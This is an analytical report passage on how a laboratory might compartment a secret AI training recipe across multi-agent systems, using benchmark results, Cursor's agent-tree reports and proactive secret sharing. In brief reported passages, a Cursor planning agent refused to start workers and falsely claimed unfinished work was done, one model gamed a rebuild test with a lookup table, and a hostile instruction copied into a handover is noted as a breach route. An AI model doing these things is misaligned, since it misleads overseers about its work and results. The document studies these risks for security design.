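A team of ten lost a third of the single agent's success rate at Level I and 85% of it at Level III. The exact losses are uncertain because the three figures above average about 62%, while Liu and colleagues elsewhere report an average of 34.4% for this model in teams of two. The pattern across levels is more reliable, since all three models did worse as tasks needed more communication.

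The agents in these teams exchanged information readily, unlike the HiddenBench agents, but many could not turn it into a correct answer. Some answered too early, including one that had heard from only 28 of 100 agents. Others received everything they needed and then miscalculated. In some runs the agents never agreed, and one group of 100 submitted 12 different answers.

In about a quarter of the runs that Liu and colleagues checked for informal leaders, one agent became a leader, meaning it received more than 1.5 times the average number of messages. At Level III, none of the runs with a leader succeeded, while 33.3% of the others did. At Level I the difference was small, with success rates of 56.8% with a leader and 62.1% without. Liu and colleagues think the amount of data overwhelmed leaders on complex tasks. That is plausible, but they did not assign leaders at random, so leaders may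 have emerged more often in runs that were already going badly.

This seems to conflict with the 18 points that hubs gained in He and colleagues' experiment. The difference is most likely due to load, since a hub in that experiment read a handful of short facts, whereas a Level III leader had to process everyone's data. An integrator is useful as long as it can handle what it receives, so a laboratory that limits how much each integrator reads may lose less performance than it expects.

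### Where the five-part recipe falls

Different steps in making a recipe belong at different levels.

| Step | Closest level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best schedule found by sixteen workers | I | The workers can compare scores from the same test |
| Fit the post-training method to the raw model | II | Each stage needs results from the stage before it |
| Write the dependency notes | II or III | It depends on how many parts affect one another |

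If the parts did not interact, the whole recipe would be at Level I, because the best combination would consist of the best choice for each part. The invented scores used earlier for two schedules and two architectures illustrate an interaction. A schedule worker that tests on the old architecture gets 70.0 with the old schedule and 69.2 with the new one, so it recommends the old schedule. An architecture worker that tests with the old schedule gets 70.0 with the old architecture and 71.0 with the new one, so it recommends the new architecture. Peers that merged these recommendations would get a model that scores 71.0, which is 2.1 points below the 73.1 that the new schedule and new architecture score together, even though each worker reported its best result accurately.

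The size of the interaction is the new schedule's effect with the new architecture minus its effect with the old one:

(73.1 − 71.0) − (69.2 − 70.0) = 2.9

Separate recommendations are enough only when this figure is zero. Otherwise, the agents have to compare combinations or leave the comparison to a program that merges by test score.

If only one or two of the six pairs of parts interact, the notes are close to Level II, and the agents concerned can talk to each other without involving the others. If most pairs interact, or if some effects appear only when three parts change together, the notes are at Level III. Agents usually learn which case applies only after running the experiments.

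### Teams with and without a central agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares teams with and without a central agent on more realistic work, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. The current version covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, with the same total budget for single agents and teams. In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralized team, all the agents debate until they agree. Independent agents never communicate, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.

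| Design | Who reads the results | Average success | "Error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | That agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | A final step that only joins them | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Centralized team | The orchestrator | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Decentralized team | Every agent | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid of the two | The orchestrator and some peers | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The current version defines the figures in the last column as estimates of the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, based on the text that agents produced. They do not show that independent agents made 17 times as many mistakes, and the definition is hard to apply to independent agents because they do not coordinate. Kim and colleagues also divide a team's rate of failed tasks by a single agent's, and report a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table imply ratios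 of 1.18 for independent agents, 1.01 for centralized teams and 0.98 for decentralized ones. The figures in the last column also did not significantly predict success once the analysis accounted for other features of coordination. They are therefore weak evidence that a team needs an orchestrator to catch its errors.

Agents that could not communicate had clearly lower success rates, but agents that communicated through an orchestrator did about as well on average as those that communicated directly. The type of task mattered much more. In financial analysis, where agents could research separate topics in parallel, success rose from 34.9% for a single agent to 63.1% for centralized teams and 60.9% for decentralized ones. In a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the one before, success fell from 56.8% for a single agent to 28.2% and 33.2%, respectively.

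This suggests that a laboratory can remove the orchestrator without much loss if the peer agents may talk freely. But it isn't evidence that the laboratory can also divide the information among them, because all the agents had the same tools and could look up what they needed. The decentralized agents also read one another's work, so every agent acted as an integrator.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams of agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Better models will pass that mark on more kinds of work. Laboratories may then prefer one fully informed agent for its performance alone, at least when the job fits in one context, and dividing the work into compartments would sacrifice more performance than it does now.

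### From these tests to secret research

Research on a secret recipe differs from these tests in several ways, some of which make the tests too pessimistic and others too optimistic.

The tasks are artificial, which can bias the benchmark results in both directions. The shared facts in HiddenBench are chosen to mislead, unlike real experimental results. The Silo-Bench agents could exchange messages or files and submit answers, but they couldn't run code, so they had to add and sort numbers in text. A laboratory's agents would write a short program. They could also test a doubtful combination, which no agent in HiddenBench could do. These differences suggest that the benchmarks exaggerate what peers would lose. But a HiddenBench task has about a dozen short facts, a few possible answers and a guarantee that the facts determine the right one. An agent in a research project has to recognize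 which of its hundreds of results would matter to a colleague whose work it has never seen. That is probably much harder, and the benchmarks understate this difficulty.

The tests are too pessimistic because most of the worst figures come from models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which are well behind today's best. Better models don't fix everything, though. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still scored only 43.1% when its agents took turns and nothing steered the discussion. The results of 88% to 100% came from newer models using a good protocol.

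The most important difference is that the agents in all these tests were allowed to tell one another everything, which compartments forbid. The groups that did well used that freedom, so the tests are too optimistic about compartmented systems. On the 18 HiddenBench tasks, full disclosure raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 92.6%, and a strict compartment would block that disclosure. Rules about what an agent may say could also discourage it from objecting, and discussion helps less when agents withhold disagreement, according to *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026). A more capable model would not solve this, because it would still lack the facts that other agents are not allowed to send it.

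The high scores are therefore a fair guide to what peers can do within one compartment, where they may talk openly. A group split across compartments can approach those scores only if the rules let its members share the few facts that must be considered together, such as the schedule's need for a stabilizing layer. Someone has to identify those facts, which is hard for peers who each see only one part.

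## Multi-level hierarchies

Peer agents that each see one part of a recipe have trouble telling which of their facts belong together. A planning tree gives the job of connecting those facts to several planners, so that none of them has to read everything. The planner at the top, called the root, divides the request into slices and gives each slice to a sub-planner. The sub-planner decides what work its slice needs, briefs the workers, reads their handovers and writes a summary for the root. If the slice is still too large, the sub-planner can divide it again.

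The fictional laboratory already has a very shallow tree, with one orchestrator directly above 64 workers. A multi-level hierarchy would put sub-planners in between.

### Depth for scale and depth for secrecy

Developers usually add levels to keep a planner's context from filling up. *Orchestral AI* (2026), which presents software for building agents, recommends subagents for work that takes a lot of trial and error. The subagent goes through material that may prove irrelevant, "returning only essential information to the parent agent's context".

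A level added for scale removes failed runs and error messages and passes the best result up. If sixteen workers try several hundred schedules, it reports the schedule that won, which is the essential information a laboratory with a secret needs to protect. A level added for secrecy has to withhold that schedule and pass up whatever else the root needs for planning. The two kinds of hierarchy have the same structure but differ in their instructions for writing summaries.

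A laboratory also cannot rely on a summary to happen to omit the details it wants to protect. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) discusses two methods that train agents to merge results. Both rely on a language model's summaries, which the paper calls "lossy and uncalibrated", meaning that they drop details and give the reader no reliable sign of how far to trust the rest.

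### Counting what the root reads

Suppose each of the 64 workers produces 50,000 tokens of notes, code and test output, and hands over 1,000. Together they produce 3.2 million tokens. If a single orchestrator reads all the handovers, it reads 64,000 tokens, or 2% of the total.

An added level could have eight sub-planners, each in charge of eight workers. Each sub-planner reads 8,000 tokens of handovers and writes a 1,000-token summary. The root reads the eight summaries, which also total 8,000 tokens, or 0.25% of what the workers produced.

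Despite this apparently large gain in secrecy, the root could still hold the whole recipe if the core of each part is short. For example, if each of the five cores fits in 100 tokens (about 75 words), together they take up 500 tokens, one-sixteenth of what the root can read.

Adding levels doesn't solve this, because summarizing removes bulky detail but can still pass on a compact idea. If every planner had only two agents below it, the laboratory would need six levels of planners for its 64 workers, and the root would still read 2,000 tokens, four times the length of the core. With eight sub-planners, the laboratory would have to cap each summary at 62 tokens to make them too short, combined, to hold the whole core, and most of it could still get through.

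### How few words an idea needs

Whether 100 tokens is realistic depends on the part of the recipe. An optimizer schedule could easily fit, but a data mixture with hundreds of sources would not. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a few lines of pseudocode as an example of an easily shared insight.

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) measured how much a short note helped a model play 56 small text games with hidden rules. The designer of each game stated all its rules in at most 300 characters, or roughly 75 tokens. The model reached the goal in 95.8% of attempts with the note and 0.6% without it. Liu built the games so that the rules would fit, so the result shows that a short note can contain everything a capable reader needs, but not how often real research is that compact.

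*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) also provides evidence, from language model training. It is based on a public contest to train GPT-2, a small model, as fast as possible. The researchers gave agents the training script behind one record and a hint about the change that produced the next record, then measured how much of the time saving the agents recovered. If the record fell from 10 minutes to 8 and an agent reached 9.2, the agent recovered 40% of the saving.

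The best model, o3-mini, recovered about 40% on average when given short pseudocode as a hint. It recovered 16% to 26% with a description in ordinary prose, depending on how the agent searched for solutions, and 12% to 25% with a hint in the style of a short research paper. No agent averaged more than 20% without a hint, so the prose descriptions helped little. A laboratory in 2025 could therefore have protected much of a method by leaving out the exact steps.

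Newer models seem to need less information to rebuild a tool. In *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit SecureBio tested whether agents could rebuild published AI tools for biology. Each agent had the training data, one graphics processor for twelve hours and no internet access. Some agents also received the full paper describing the tool, while others received only its abstract. The table shows the results for ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences, as a percentage of the original tool's score.

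| Model | Abstract only | Full paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0 | 109.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 87.1 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9 | 76.7 |

ProteinMPNN's own training code, run within the same limits, reached 89%. On a second tool, which designs molecules and whose code is secret, all four models came within two percentage points of the original or beat it, with or without the full paper. An average attempt cost $12.73 for the molecule tool and $19.22 for ProteinMPNN.

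These figures overstate the risk to secrecy for several reasons. The agents may have remembered ProteinMPNN, because its code is public. An automated check found signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, but in only three of 24 at the molecule tool. The molecule score was also easy to reach, since it only counted how many molecules were chemically valid. And the agents received the right training data, which a thief would have to find.

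No agent clearly rebuilt the most complex tool, RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures. Some attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 100%, but it had submitted a lookup table of known structures. The agents' failure to rebuild RFdiffusion3 is weak evidence that complexity protects a tool, because the original training code scored zero within the same twelve hours.

A scientific abstract is a good model of what a sub-planner would write if told to leave out the details, because it names the approach and the result but omits the settings. If a capable agent can rebuild most of a tool's function from an abstract, omitting the settings is not enough to protect the recipe.

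### What a summary has to leave out

The sub-planner in charge of schedules could report the same result in several ways. The examples below are invented.

| Summary for the root | What the root can do with it | What a thief would get |
|---|---|---|
| Keep adjustments large for 80% of training, then cut them in three equal steps. Needs the stabilizing layer. | Plan anything that involves the schedule | The schedule |
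| A schedule that stays high and then drops in steps beats one that falls smoothly. Needs the stabilizing layer. | Plan nearly as well | The idea, with a few settings left to find |
| S3 gains 2.1 points with A2. Needs the stabilizing layer. | Tell the architecture sub-planner to keep the layer | One dependency |
| S3 scores 73.1 with A2. | Choose between candidates | Almost nothing |

Many organizations would probably treat the summary that describes a schedule that drops in steps as harmless, because it contains no numbers. It is also the one that resembles an abstract. To protect the schedule, a summary has to omit both the idea and the settings, and keep only what other parts of the project must know: a label, a score and a list of needs. Dr. Chen's sanitized summary in the RAND scenario does this.

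A list of what a slice needs still reveals something about its contents. An outsider who learns that a schedule needs a stabilizing layer can guess that the schedule uses unusually large adjustments. A root orchestrator that collects these lists from every slice can write the dependency notes, but it can also infer a little about the rest of the recipe.

A laboratory could test a summary format before relying on it. It would give the summary to a fresh model instance with no other access, provide the data and computing power a likely thief would have, and measure how much of the improvement the instance recovers. Muthupandiyan and colleagues did something similar, and their costs suggest the test would be cheap for small models. The result would soon be out of date, though, because next year's models may recover more from the same summary.

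### Where to draw the slices

Each sub-planner's exposure to the recipe depends on which workers it directs. The fictional laboratory can divide its 64 workers among eight sub-planners in at least three ways.

| Each sub-planner directs | Most that one sub-planner could hold | Pairs of parts it can compare without the root |
|---|---|---|
| Eight workers on one part | 20% | None |
| Four workers on each of two parts | 43% | One |
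| Two workers on each of four parts | 100% | All six |

A developer who cared only about speed might well choose the mixed teams with two workers on every part, because each team could then test complete recipes. This is the worst choice for secrecy, since it could create eight more instances with full-recipe exposure.

If each sub-planner handles a single part, every interaction between parts has to go through the root, because information from two branches is first combined at the lowest planner above both. To work out from summaries that the new schedule fails with the old architecture, the root would need to know a good deal about both.

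Giving each team two parts of the recipe is a reasonable compromise. Eight sub-planners are enough to cover all six pairs of parts, with two pairs covered twice, and no sub-planner would hold more than 43% of the recipe. An ordinary program could compare the teams' scores. But each part would have four sub-planners, and if they did not know about one another, they might all have their workers run the same experiments. Effects that involve three parts would also remain a problem for the root.

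### How Cursor came to use a tree

Cursor, which makes a code editor, ran into duplicate work on a large scale. In 2026 it published three reports by Wilson Lin on building programs with hundreds of agents.

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Lin, describes a first system in which all agents had equal rank. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and locked the file while updating it. Agents held the locks for too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. A version without locks was more robust, but the agents made small, safe changes and avoided difficult tasks, and none took responsibility for a hard problem from start to finish.

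Cursor next tried several designs with separate roles, which Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*. One version planned all the work in advance. It could not adjust when agents discovered new problems, and some agents went in the wrong direction until the next round. Another version put a single agent in charge of planning, exploring, starting workers, and reviewing and merging their code. That agent began to pause at random, refused to start more than a few workers, did the work itself and claimed to have finished when it had not. Lin concluded that the agent had too many jobs at once.

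The orchestrator in the fictional laboratory has a similar list of jobs. Cursor's agents ran on models that are now about a year old, and current models would presumably cope better. But Cursor's experience suggests that a laboratory may want to divide the orchestrator's job for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

The design that worked was a tree:

- A root planner owns the whole request. It writes no code, and it does not know which agents pick up its tasks.
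- When a planner finds its area too large, it starts sub-planners that own narrower slices. They can do the same.
- Workers carry out single tasks. They do not communicate with other workers, and each sends one handover to the planner that requested the task.

Cursor also gave agents periodic fresh starts to keep them from drifting from the goal. The system ran for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser. Lin describes the browser as a proof of concept that fell far short of polished software.

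An earlier version of Cursor's system had an integrator agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts between changes. It became a bottleneck because hundreds of workers had to pass their work through it, so Cursor removed it and let the workers resolve conflicts themselves. This is encouraging for a laboratory, because it means a large project can do without a single agent that inspects every change. However, the work still had to be integrated, and Cursor later brought back part of the integrator's role.

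### Rebuilding SQLite

The improved system had to build SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the agents received the 835-page manual but no source code, tests or internet access. Cursor then graded the result on a public suite of millions of database queries, which the agents did not know about. It ran the old and new systems with four combinations of planner and worker models.

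| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the tests passed within four hours, across model combinations | 11–77% | 73–85% |
| Merge conflicts with Grok 4.5 | More than 70,000 in under two hours | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts over the most disputed file, Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages, Grok 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of code with Fable 5 as planner | 64,305 | 9,908 |
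| Lines of code with Opus 4.8 as planner | 19,013 | 4,645 |

A merge conflict occurs when two agents change the same code in incompatible ways. Lin stopped the old system's Grok run early because the conflicts kept accelerating. Given more time, the new system passed the whole suite with every combination.

Both systems used planners and workers, so these results compare a badly coordinated tree with a well coordinated one, not a tree with a single orchestrator. Cursor also changed many things between the two systems, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

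The division of labour supports the point about compact ideas. Workers accounted for at least 69% of the tokens in every run and more than 90% in most. In the cheapest run, Opus 4.8 planned and a less expensive model, Composer 2.5, did the work. That run used 2.6 billion tokens, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. The planners produced only a small fraction of those tokens but made the main design decisions, so a thief who read only the planners' contexts would get those decisions without seeing most of the text.

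### What the planners had to share

Separate planners in the old system often built the same thing twice without detecting the duplication, a problem Lin calls "split-brain design". For example, three of the 54 packages in the old Grok run were for SQL. Planners that had information about each other sometimes kept reversing each other's changes to the same files.

Cursor solved these problems mostly by moving information between branches of the tree.

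| Problem | Cursor's remedy | Who learns more as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Two planners build the same thing | Planners make design decisions themselves and let no two branches decide the same question | The planners nearest the root |
| Planners reverse each other's changes | Agents record decisions in shared design documents | Any agent that reads the documents |
| Workers' changes collide | A neutral agent resolves the conflict | The neutral agent, which sees both sides |
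| Agents avoid changes to core code | An agent may make such a change and leave a comment with its reasons | Every agent whose code stops working |
| Agents meet the same surprises repeatedly | Agents write a common guide, and each new agent receives its index | Every agent |

The shared guide, which Cursor calls the Field Guide, is the most dangerous of these for secrecy. The agents decide what goes into it, limited only by a line count. Lin reports promising early results from recording surprises, meaning things a model would not expect from its training. In a research project, an unexpected result that saves the next agent time is very often the secret itself. A 500-token guide could hold the core of the five-part recipe. If the fictional laboratory gave such a guide to its root, eight sub-planners and 64 workers, the number of instances with full-recipe exposure would rise from one to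 73.

Shared design documents are easier to restrict, because an agent has to open them. A laboratory could give each document its own access list, so that the architecture sub-planner could read the decision about the stabilizing layer but not the schedule itself. In Cursor's version, code that depends on a decision also carries a reference to the document, and the compiler, an ordinary program that turns code into something a computer can run, checks that reference. When a decision changes, software can therefore find everything that depends on it. This would suit sealed references, because a laboratory could notify the affected sub-planners that a decision had changed without telling them what it was. Someone would still have to read both sides of a real contradiction to settle it.

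The neutral agent that resolves conflicts does the old integrator's job on a smaller scale. It needs to read only the two conflicting changes, much like an instance that diagnoses a failure between two parts of a recipe. An instance that resolved every conflict would gradually learn as much of the recipe as an orchestrator knows, so a laboratory should start a new instance for each conflict.

Lin says explicitly that Cursor wanted throughput. Each worker could read its own copy of the whole codebase, and planners regularly pulled in the latest version. Handovers contained concerns, findings and thoughts as well as the finished work. During the browser project, Cursor ran all the agents on one large machine and logged every message, so a single breach could have exposed everything. These choices were sensible for a company that had nothing to hide from its own agents, but they mean that the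 reports do not show how well a tree works when its branches are not allowed to read one another's work.

SQLite is also much easier to divide than research on a secret recipe. The manual describes what the finished program should do, and the models had probably learned the usual structure of a database in training, so a root planner could assign the main components at the start. A training method still being developed has no such manual, so a laboratory's root planner would have to divide the work again as results came in. Each time, some sub-planner would need to learn about another part of the recipe.

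### What gets lost on the way up

A tree can also lose information that the laboratory wanted the root to have. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, estimates how much. In 600 records of research agents at work, a single search result made it into the agent's next message 57.1% of the time. In a separate set of records from multi-agent systems, about one brief in sixteen was misunderstood or went off target. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of findings that survives each additional level:

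0.571 × 0.939 ≈ 0.54

In the same model, if N findings pass through k equal levels of planning, the root receives only N^(1/k) items. For 64 findings, that is 64 items with one level, 8 with two levels and 4 with three. Adding levels also reduces the number of findings that reach the final answer, from about 9 with one level to 5 with two levels and between 2 and 3 with three.

These estimates are rough. The calculation counts a search result that an agent ignores as a loss, even if the result was useless. The rate for misunderstood briefs is also based largely on a single software framework. The direction of the estimates is still plausible, because a summary cannot add findings that its sources lacked.

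Agents keep the findings that seem important, and those are usually the ones a thief would want. A level that drops 46% of the findings may therefore drop very little of the recipe's value, so this loss should not be treated as protection.

In that model, adding levels reduces the number of errors that reach the root. The root's context lasts for the whole project and is hard to remove things from, so an error that enters it tends to stay. With more levels, the root reads fewer items and takes in fewer errors, but findings are also lost. Given this trade-off, the best depth in the model is two or three levels for realistic tasks, and only nine for a task with ten quadrillion findings. A laboratory that wanted many levels for secrecy would therefore have to accept worse performance.

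Even two-level hierarchies are unusual in practice. Of 7,244 working sessions with the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, only 7.8% started a subagent, and none of those subagents started another. Cursor's tree is an exception, but there is little experience of how deeper trees behave in ordinary use.

The findings most at risk are the ones a laboratory needs for its dependency notes. Liu compared several ways of passing on knowledge about the text games. In each sequence, agents attempted the same game eight times, from a different starting position each time. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's average score on the later attempts, for the ten games where passing notes lowered its score most.

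| What the agent knows about earlier attempts | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A 300-character note, based on the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note, based on the full record of all attempts | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| Its own memory, because one agent makes every attempt | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent did no harm, and a single shortening of the record to 300 characters did some. Most of the damage came from basing each note on the previous one. Agents left out odd observations they did not understand, so the next agent could not connect them with odd things it saw itself. Rules that took several attempts to work out were lost this way, while rules that were obvious after one attempt survived.

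Liu studied chains of agents, which pass one note along, whereas a tree merges different reports. Knowledge that a single worker has fully worked out should therefore travel up a tree fairly well. But the evidence for a dependency between two parts is split across two slices. Suppose a schedule worker reports that training became unstable in a few runs, and an architecture worker reports that a certain layer seems to do nothing. Neither remark looks important within its own slice, so both sub-planners leave them out. The root therefore lacks the evidence that the layer kept the new schedule stable.

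The best remedy in Liu's experiments was to let the writer of each note read the full record. On the games with the greatest loss, this recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two strongest models. A sub-planner in charge of one slice could do this safely, since its eight workers' 400,000 tokens all concern a slice already exposed to it. The root could not, because the full record of all 64 workers contains the whole recipe, so the remedy can't safely be applied between slices, where the dependencies are.

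### Gains and costs of the extra level

A tree does reduce some exposures. Sub-planners can do most of the detailed reading, so the root no longer needs to see test logs, failed settings or code, which have some value to a rival even when the main ideas are known. A sub-planner with only one or two parts of the recipe can also leak far less than an orchestrator.

Dividing the recipe among sub-planners also makes briefs safer. The *PerspectiveGap* tests found that models confuse which role is responsible for which file, and may send one role the instructions meant for another. An orchestrator that made this mistake could send the new schedule to an architecture worker. A sub-planner that knows only about schedules cannot reveal the architecture in a brief, even if it makes the same mistake.

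But the tree adds eight contexts to protect, and whether they help depends on what the root reads. The table assumes that each planner has an independent 1% chance of being breached, and it leaves out the workers. As before, 87% of the recipe means all four parts and a third of the dependency notes.

| Arrangement | Peak exposure | Chance that any planner leaks | Chance of losing 87% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
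| One orchestrator | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Tree with two parts per sub-planner; the root reads the ideas | 100% | 8.6% | 1.1% |
| Tree with two parts per sub-planner; the root reads only labels, scores and needs | 43% | 8.6% | 0.06% |

If the sub-planners write ordinary summaries, the laboratory is slightly worse off than with a single orchestrator, because the root still holds the recipe and a partial leak is more than eight times as likely. If the summaries contain only labels, scores and needs, a nearly complete loss becomes much rarer. A common-cause breach with a probability of 0.5% would raise the probability of such a loss to about 0.56%, still well below the 1.5% for a single orchestrator, provided the sub-planners run on separate systems.

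Correction also becomes slower. If a schedule worker discovers that its schedule needs a certain layer, the news must pass through the schedule sub-planner, the root and the architecture sub-planner to reach the worker who is about to remove that layer. With a single orchestrator, it would pass through only one planner. If each summary kept a finding 57.1% of the time and each brief succeeded 93.9% of the time, the chance of the news arriving would fall from 54% with a single orchestrator to 29% with the hierarchy. An urgent warning would surely do better than the average search result, and a fixed field for needs would help too. Even so, workers would rely on outdated assumptions for longer, and each wasted training run costs money.

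A laboratory could shorten the path by letting the two sub-planners communicate directly, as Cursor's shared documents do. This is probably the right solution for a known dependency, since the exchange can be limited to one fact. To find a dependency that nobody has noticed yet, the sub-planners would have to share information freely, and each would end up with the other's part of the recipe.

The extra level is therefore most useful when the laboratory can group the parts that affect one another and describe the connections between groups in a few fixed fields. Retraining a model with a mostly settled method could meet both conditions. Early research on a new architecture probably would not, because the architecture may change every other part of the method and the root would keep needing explanations. Those explanations would stay in the root's context for the whole project, so a root that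 started with only labels and scores could still accumulate most of the recipe.

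## Rotating integrators

The root of a planning tree collects explanations for as long as the project lasts. A laboratory could replace it regularly with a fresh instance, before any one context holds too much. Most people would call this rotation, but the word covers three designs with very different effects on exposure:

- With full handovers, integrators take turns, and each passes everything it has learned to the next.
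- With reduced handovers, integrators also take turns, but each passes on only a short note.
- With separate merges, different integrators handle different merges, and none of them sees the others' results.

### The five-part recipe under each design

Suppose three integrators take turns at the fictional laboratory. One merges the data mixture with the architecture, the next fits a schedule to the result, and the last adds the post-training method. As before, each part is worth 20%, and the dependency notes divide evenly among the six pairs of parts.

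With full handovers, each integrator adds its own work to everything it receives, so the last one holds the whole recipe. With reduced handovers, the first integrator seals the merged data and architecture in a package and passes on only a label, a score and a list of what the package needs. The next integrator can order training runs that combine the package with various schedules and read the scores without opening the package. With separate merges, each of six integrators compares one pair of parts, and an ordinary program combines their results by score.

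| Design | Share each integrator holds | Peak exposure | Integrators above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full handovers | 43%, 70%, 100% | 100% | 2 |
| Reduced handovers | 43%, 27%, 30% | 43% | 0 |
| Separate merges | 43% for each of six | 43% | 0 |

Only reduced handovers and separate merges lower peak exposure. The figures for reduced handovers depend on nobody opening a package. If a schedule makes training unstable and the integrator has to open the package to find out why, its share rises from 27% to 70%, the same as with a full handover. Separate merges avoid this problem, but they miss any effect that involves three parts at once.

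### Thirty integrators instead of one

Full handovers can make matters worse. Suppose all the parts are ready on the first day, and the laboratory spends 30 days refining the merged recipe with a new integrator each day. If an intruder has an independent 1% chance of breaching each instance, the loss formula for copies gives

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

as the chance of losing the whole recipe. A single integrator with the same 1% risk would be far safer.

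This comparison assumes that an instance that runs for a day is as easy to breach as one that runs for a month. That is reasonable for dangers that come with every new start, such as a mistake in the new instance's permissions. Other dangers grow with running time, because an intruder who probes the system every hour gets the same number of attempts however often the integrator changes. If the risk per day is constant, the chance of a breach is

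1 − e^(−λT)

where λ is the daily rate and T is the total running time. The number of instances does not appear in the formula. A 1% risk over 30 days means about 0.03% for each one-day integrator, and the 30 of them together bring the total back to 1%.

A real system would have both kinds of risk. If each start adds 0.1% to the 1% that comes from running time, one integrator has a risk of 1.1% and 30 have a combined risk of 3.9%. The figures are invented, but under these assumptions rotation with full handovers cannot do better than a single integrator.

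### When replacing an integrator helps

These formulas treat every breach as a total loss. Rotation is more useful when the damage depends on how long a breach lasts or on what the context contains at the time.

Suppose the results arrive evenly over the 30 days, and an intruder takes control of the integrator on a random day. If the same instance runs until the end, the intruder also reads everything that arrives later and gets the whole recipe. If the laboratory replaces the instance every night, the intruder gets only what existed that day, which is about half the recipe on average. This works only if the new instance does not inherit the cause of the breach. A hostile instruction copied into the handover would compromise the new instance too, and a stolen password for the hosting platform would give the intruder access to every instance.

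Rotation also helps when an integrator's exposure builds up across jobs, such as when one instance diagnoses every conflict between parts. If the laboratory starts a new instance for each conflict and erases the old context, someone who breaks in late finds only the current problem.

An intruder could still breach one integrator this week and another next month, then combine what the two held. Cryptographers have a defence against this kind of attack, but it works only for certain secrets.

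### Proactive secret sharing

*How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) studies an attacker that moves through a network like a virus. It controls only a fraction of the machines in any one round but may eventually reach them all. *Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) presents a practical defence for secrets that must last for years. Its examples include master keys, medical records and Coca-Cola's formula, none of which the owner can simply replace when a piece leaks.

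Ordinary secret sharing splits a secret into shares so that a chosen number of them can recover it and any smaller number reveal nothing about it. Suppose the secret is 7 and the laboratory wants any two of three servers to be able to recover it. The arithmetic wraps around like a clock with eleven hours, numbered 0 to 10, so 13 becomes 2. The laboratory picks a line that equals 7 at x = 0, such as 7 + 3x, and gives each server the line's value at that server's number. Server 1 gets 10, server 2 gets 2 and server 3 gets 5.

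Two points determine a line, so servers 1 and 2 can find its value at zero by doubling the first share and subtracting the second. This gives 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 on the clock. A thief with one share learns nothing about the secret, because each of the eleven possible secrets lies on some line through that point.

Proactive secret sharing adds a regular renewal:

1. Each server secretly picks a random line that has the value 0 at zero. Suppose the three lines are x, 6x and 9x, which add up to 16x, or 5x on the clock.
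2. Each server privately sends the others the values of its line at their numbers.
3. Every server adds the three values for its own number to its old share.
4. Every server erases its old share and the values it used.

| Server | Old share | Amount added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The secret hasn't changed, because the servers added zero to it. Servers 1 and 2 now calculate it as 2 × 4 − 1 = 7. But a thief who copied server 1's old share and later steals server 2's new one gets 2 × 10 − 1 = 19, or 8 on the clock, which is wrong. The two shares lie on different lines, so the thief learns nothing about the secret by combining them.

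Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that lives for five years. With weekly renewal, an intruder must break into enough servers within one week rather than over five years. If each of the three servers has an independent 1% chance of being breached each week, the chance that an intruder collects two usable shares within five years is about 98% without renewal and about 7.5% with it. The full scheme also repairs damaged shares, provided the intruder controls fewer than half of the servers in any one period.

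### Why a research summary cannot be renewed in this way

Proactive secret sharing works because new shares are useless combined with old ones, and because the servers erase the old ones. A written research summary is still useful combined with older ones, and the older ones are not erased.

Suppose Monday's integrator writes that the best schedule stays high and then drops in steps, and Friday's writes that the new architecture needs a stabilizing layer. A thief who steals both notes can easily combine them. Even if Friday's integrator completely reworded Monday's note, the earlier version would still be true. In secret sharing, a single share can be meaningless because no server has to understand it, but an integrator's summary is useful only if the next agent can read it.

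Erasure is also harder because copies of a summary may remain in the successor's context, in backups and in logs, and a laboratory usually has good reasons to keep them.

The method could still protect the keys that open sealed handovers. Several servers could hold shares of a key and renew them every week, so that no single breach would open the archive. This would protect the handovers in storage, but an integrator that opened one would read it in full. Herzberg and colleagues mention related schemes in which servers jointly compute something, such as a digital signature, without reassembling the secret. A signature is computed with a short, fixed formula, though, and running a large language model on shares would be far slower than running it normally.

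### Why banks send people on leave

Organizations that rotate people through sensitive jobs mostly do so to catch misuse. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list mandatory vacations and duty rotations among the measures for ISL4, the second-highest level in their framework. The stated purposes are to detect anomalies that surface when the regular operator is absent and to limit long periods of unsupervised access, not to reduce what any one person knows.

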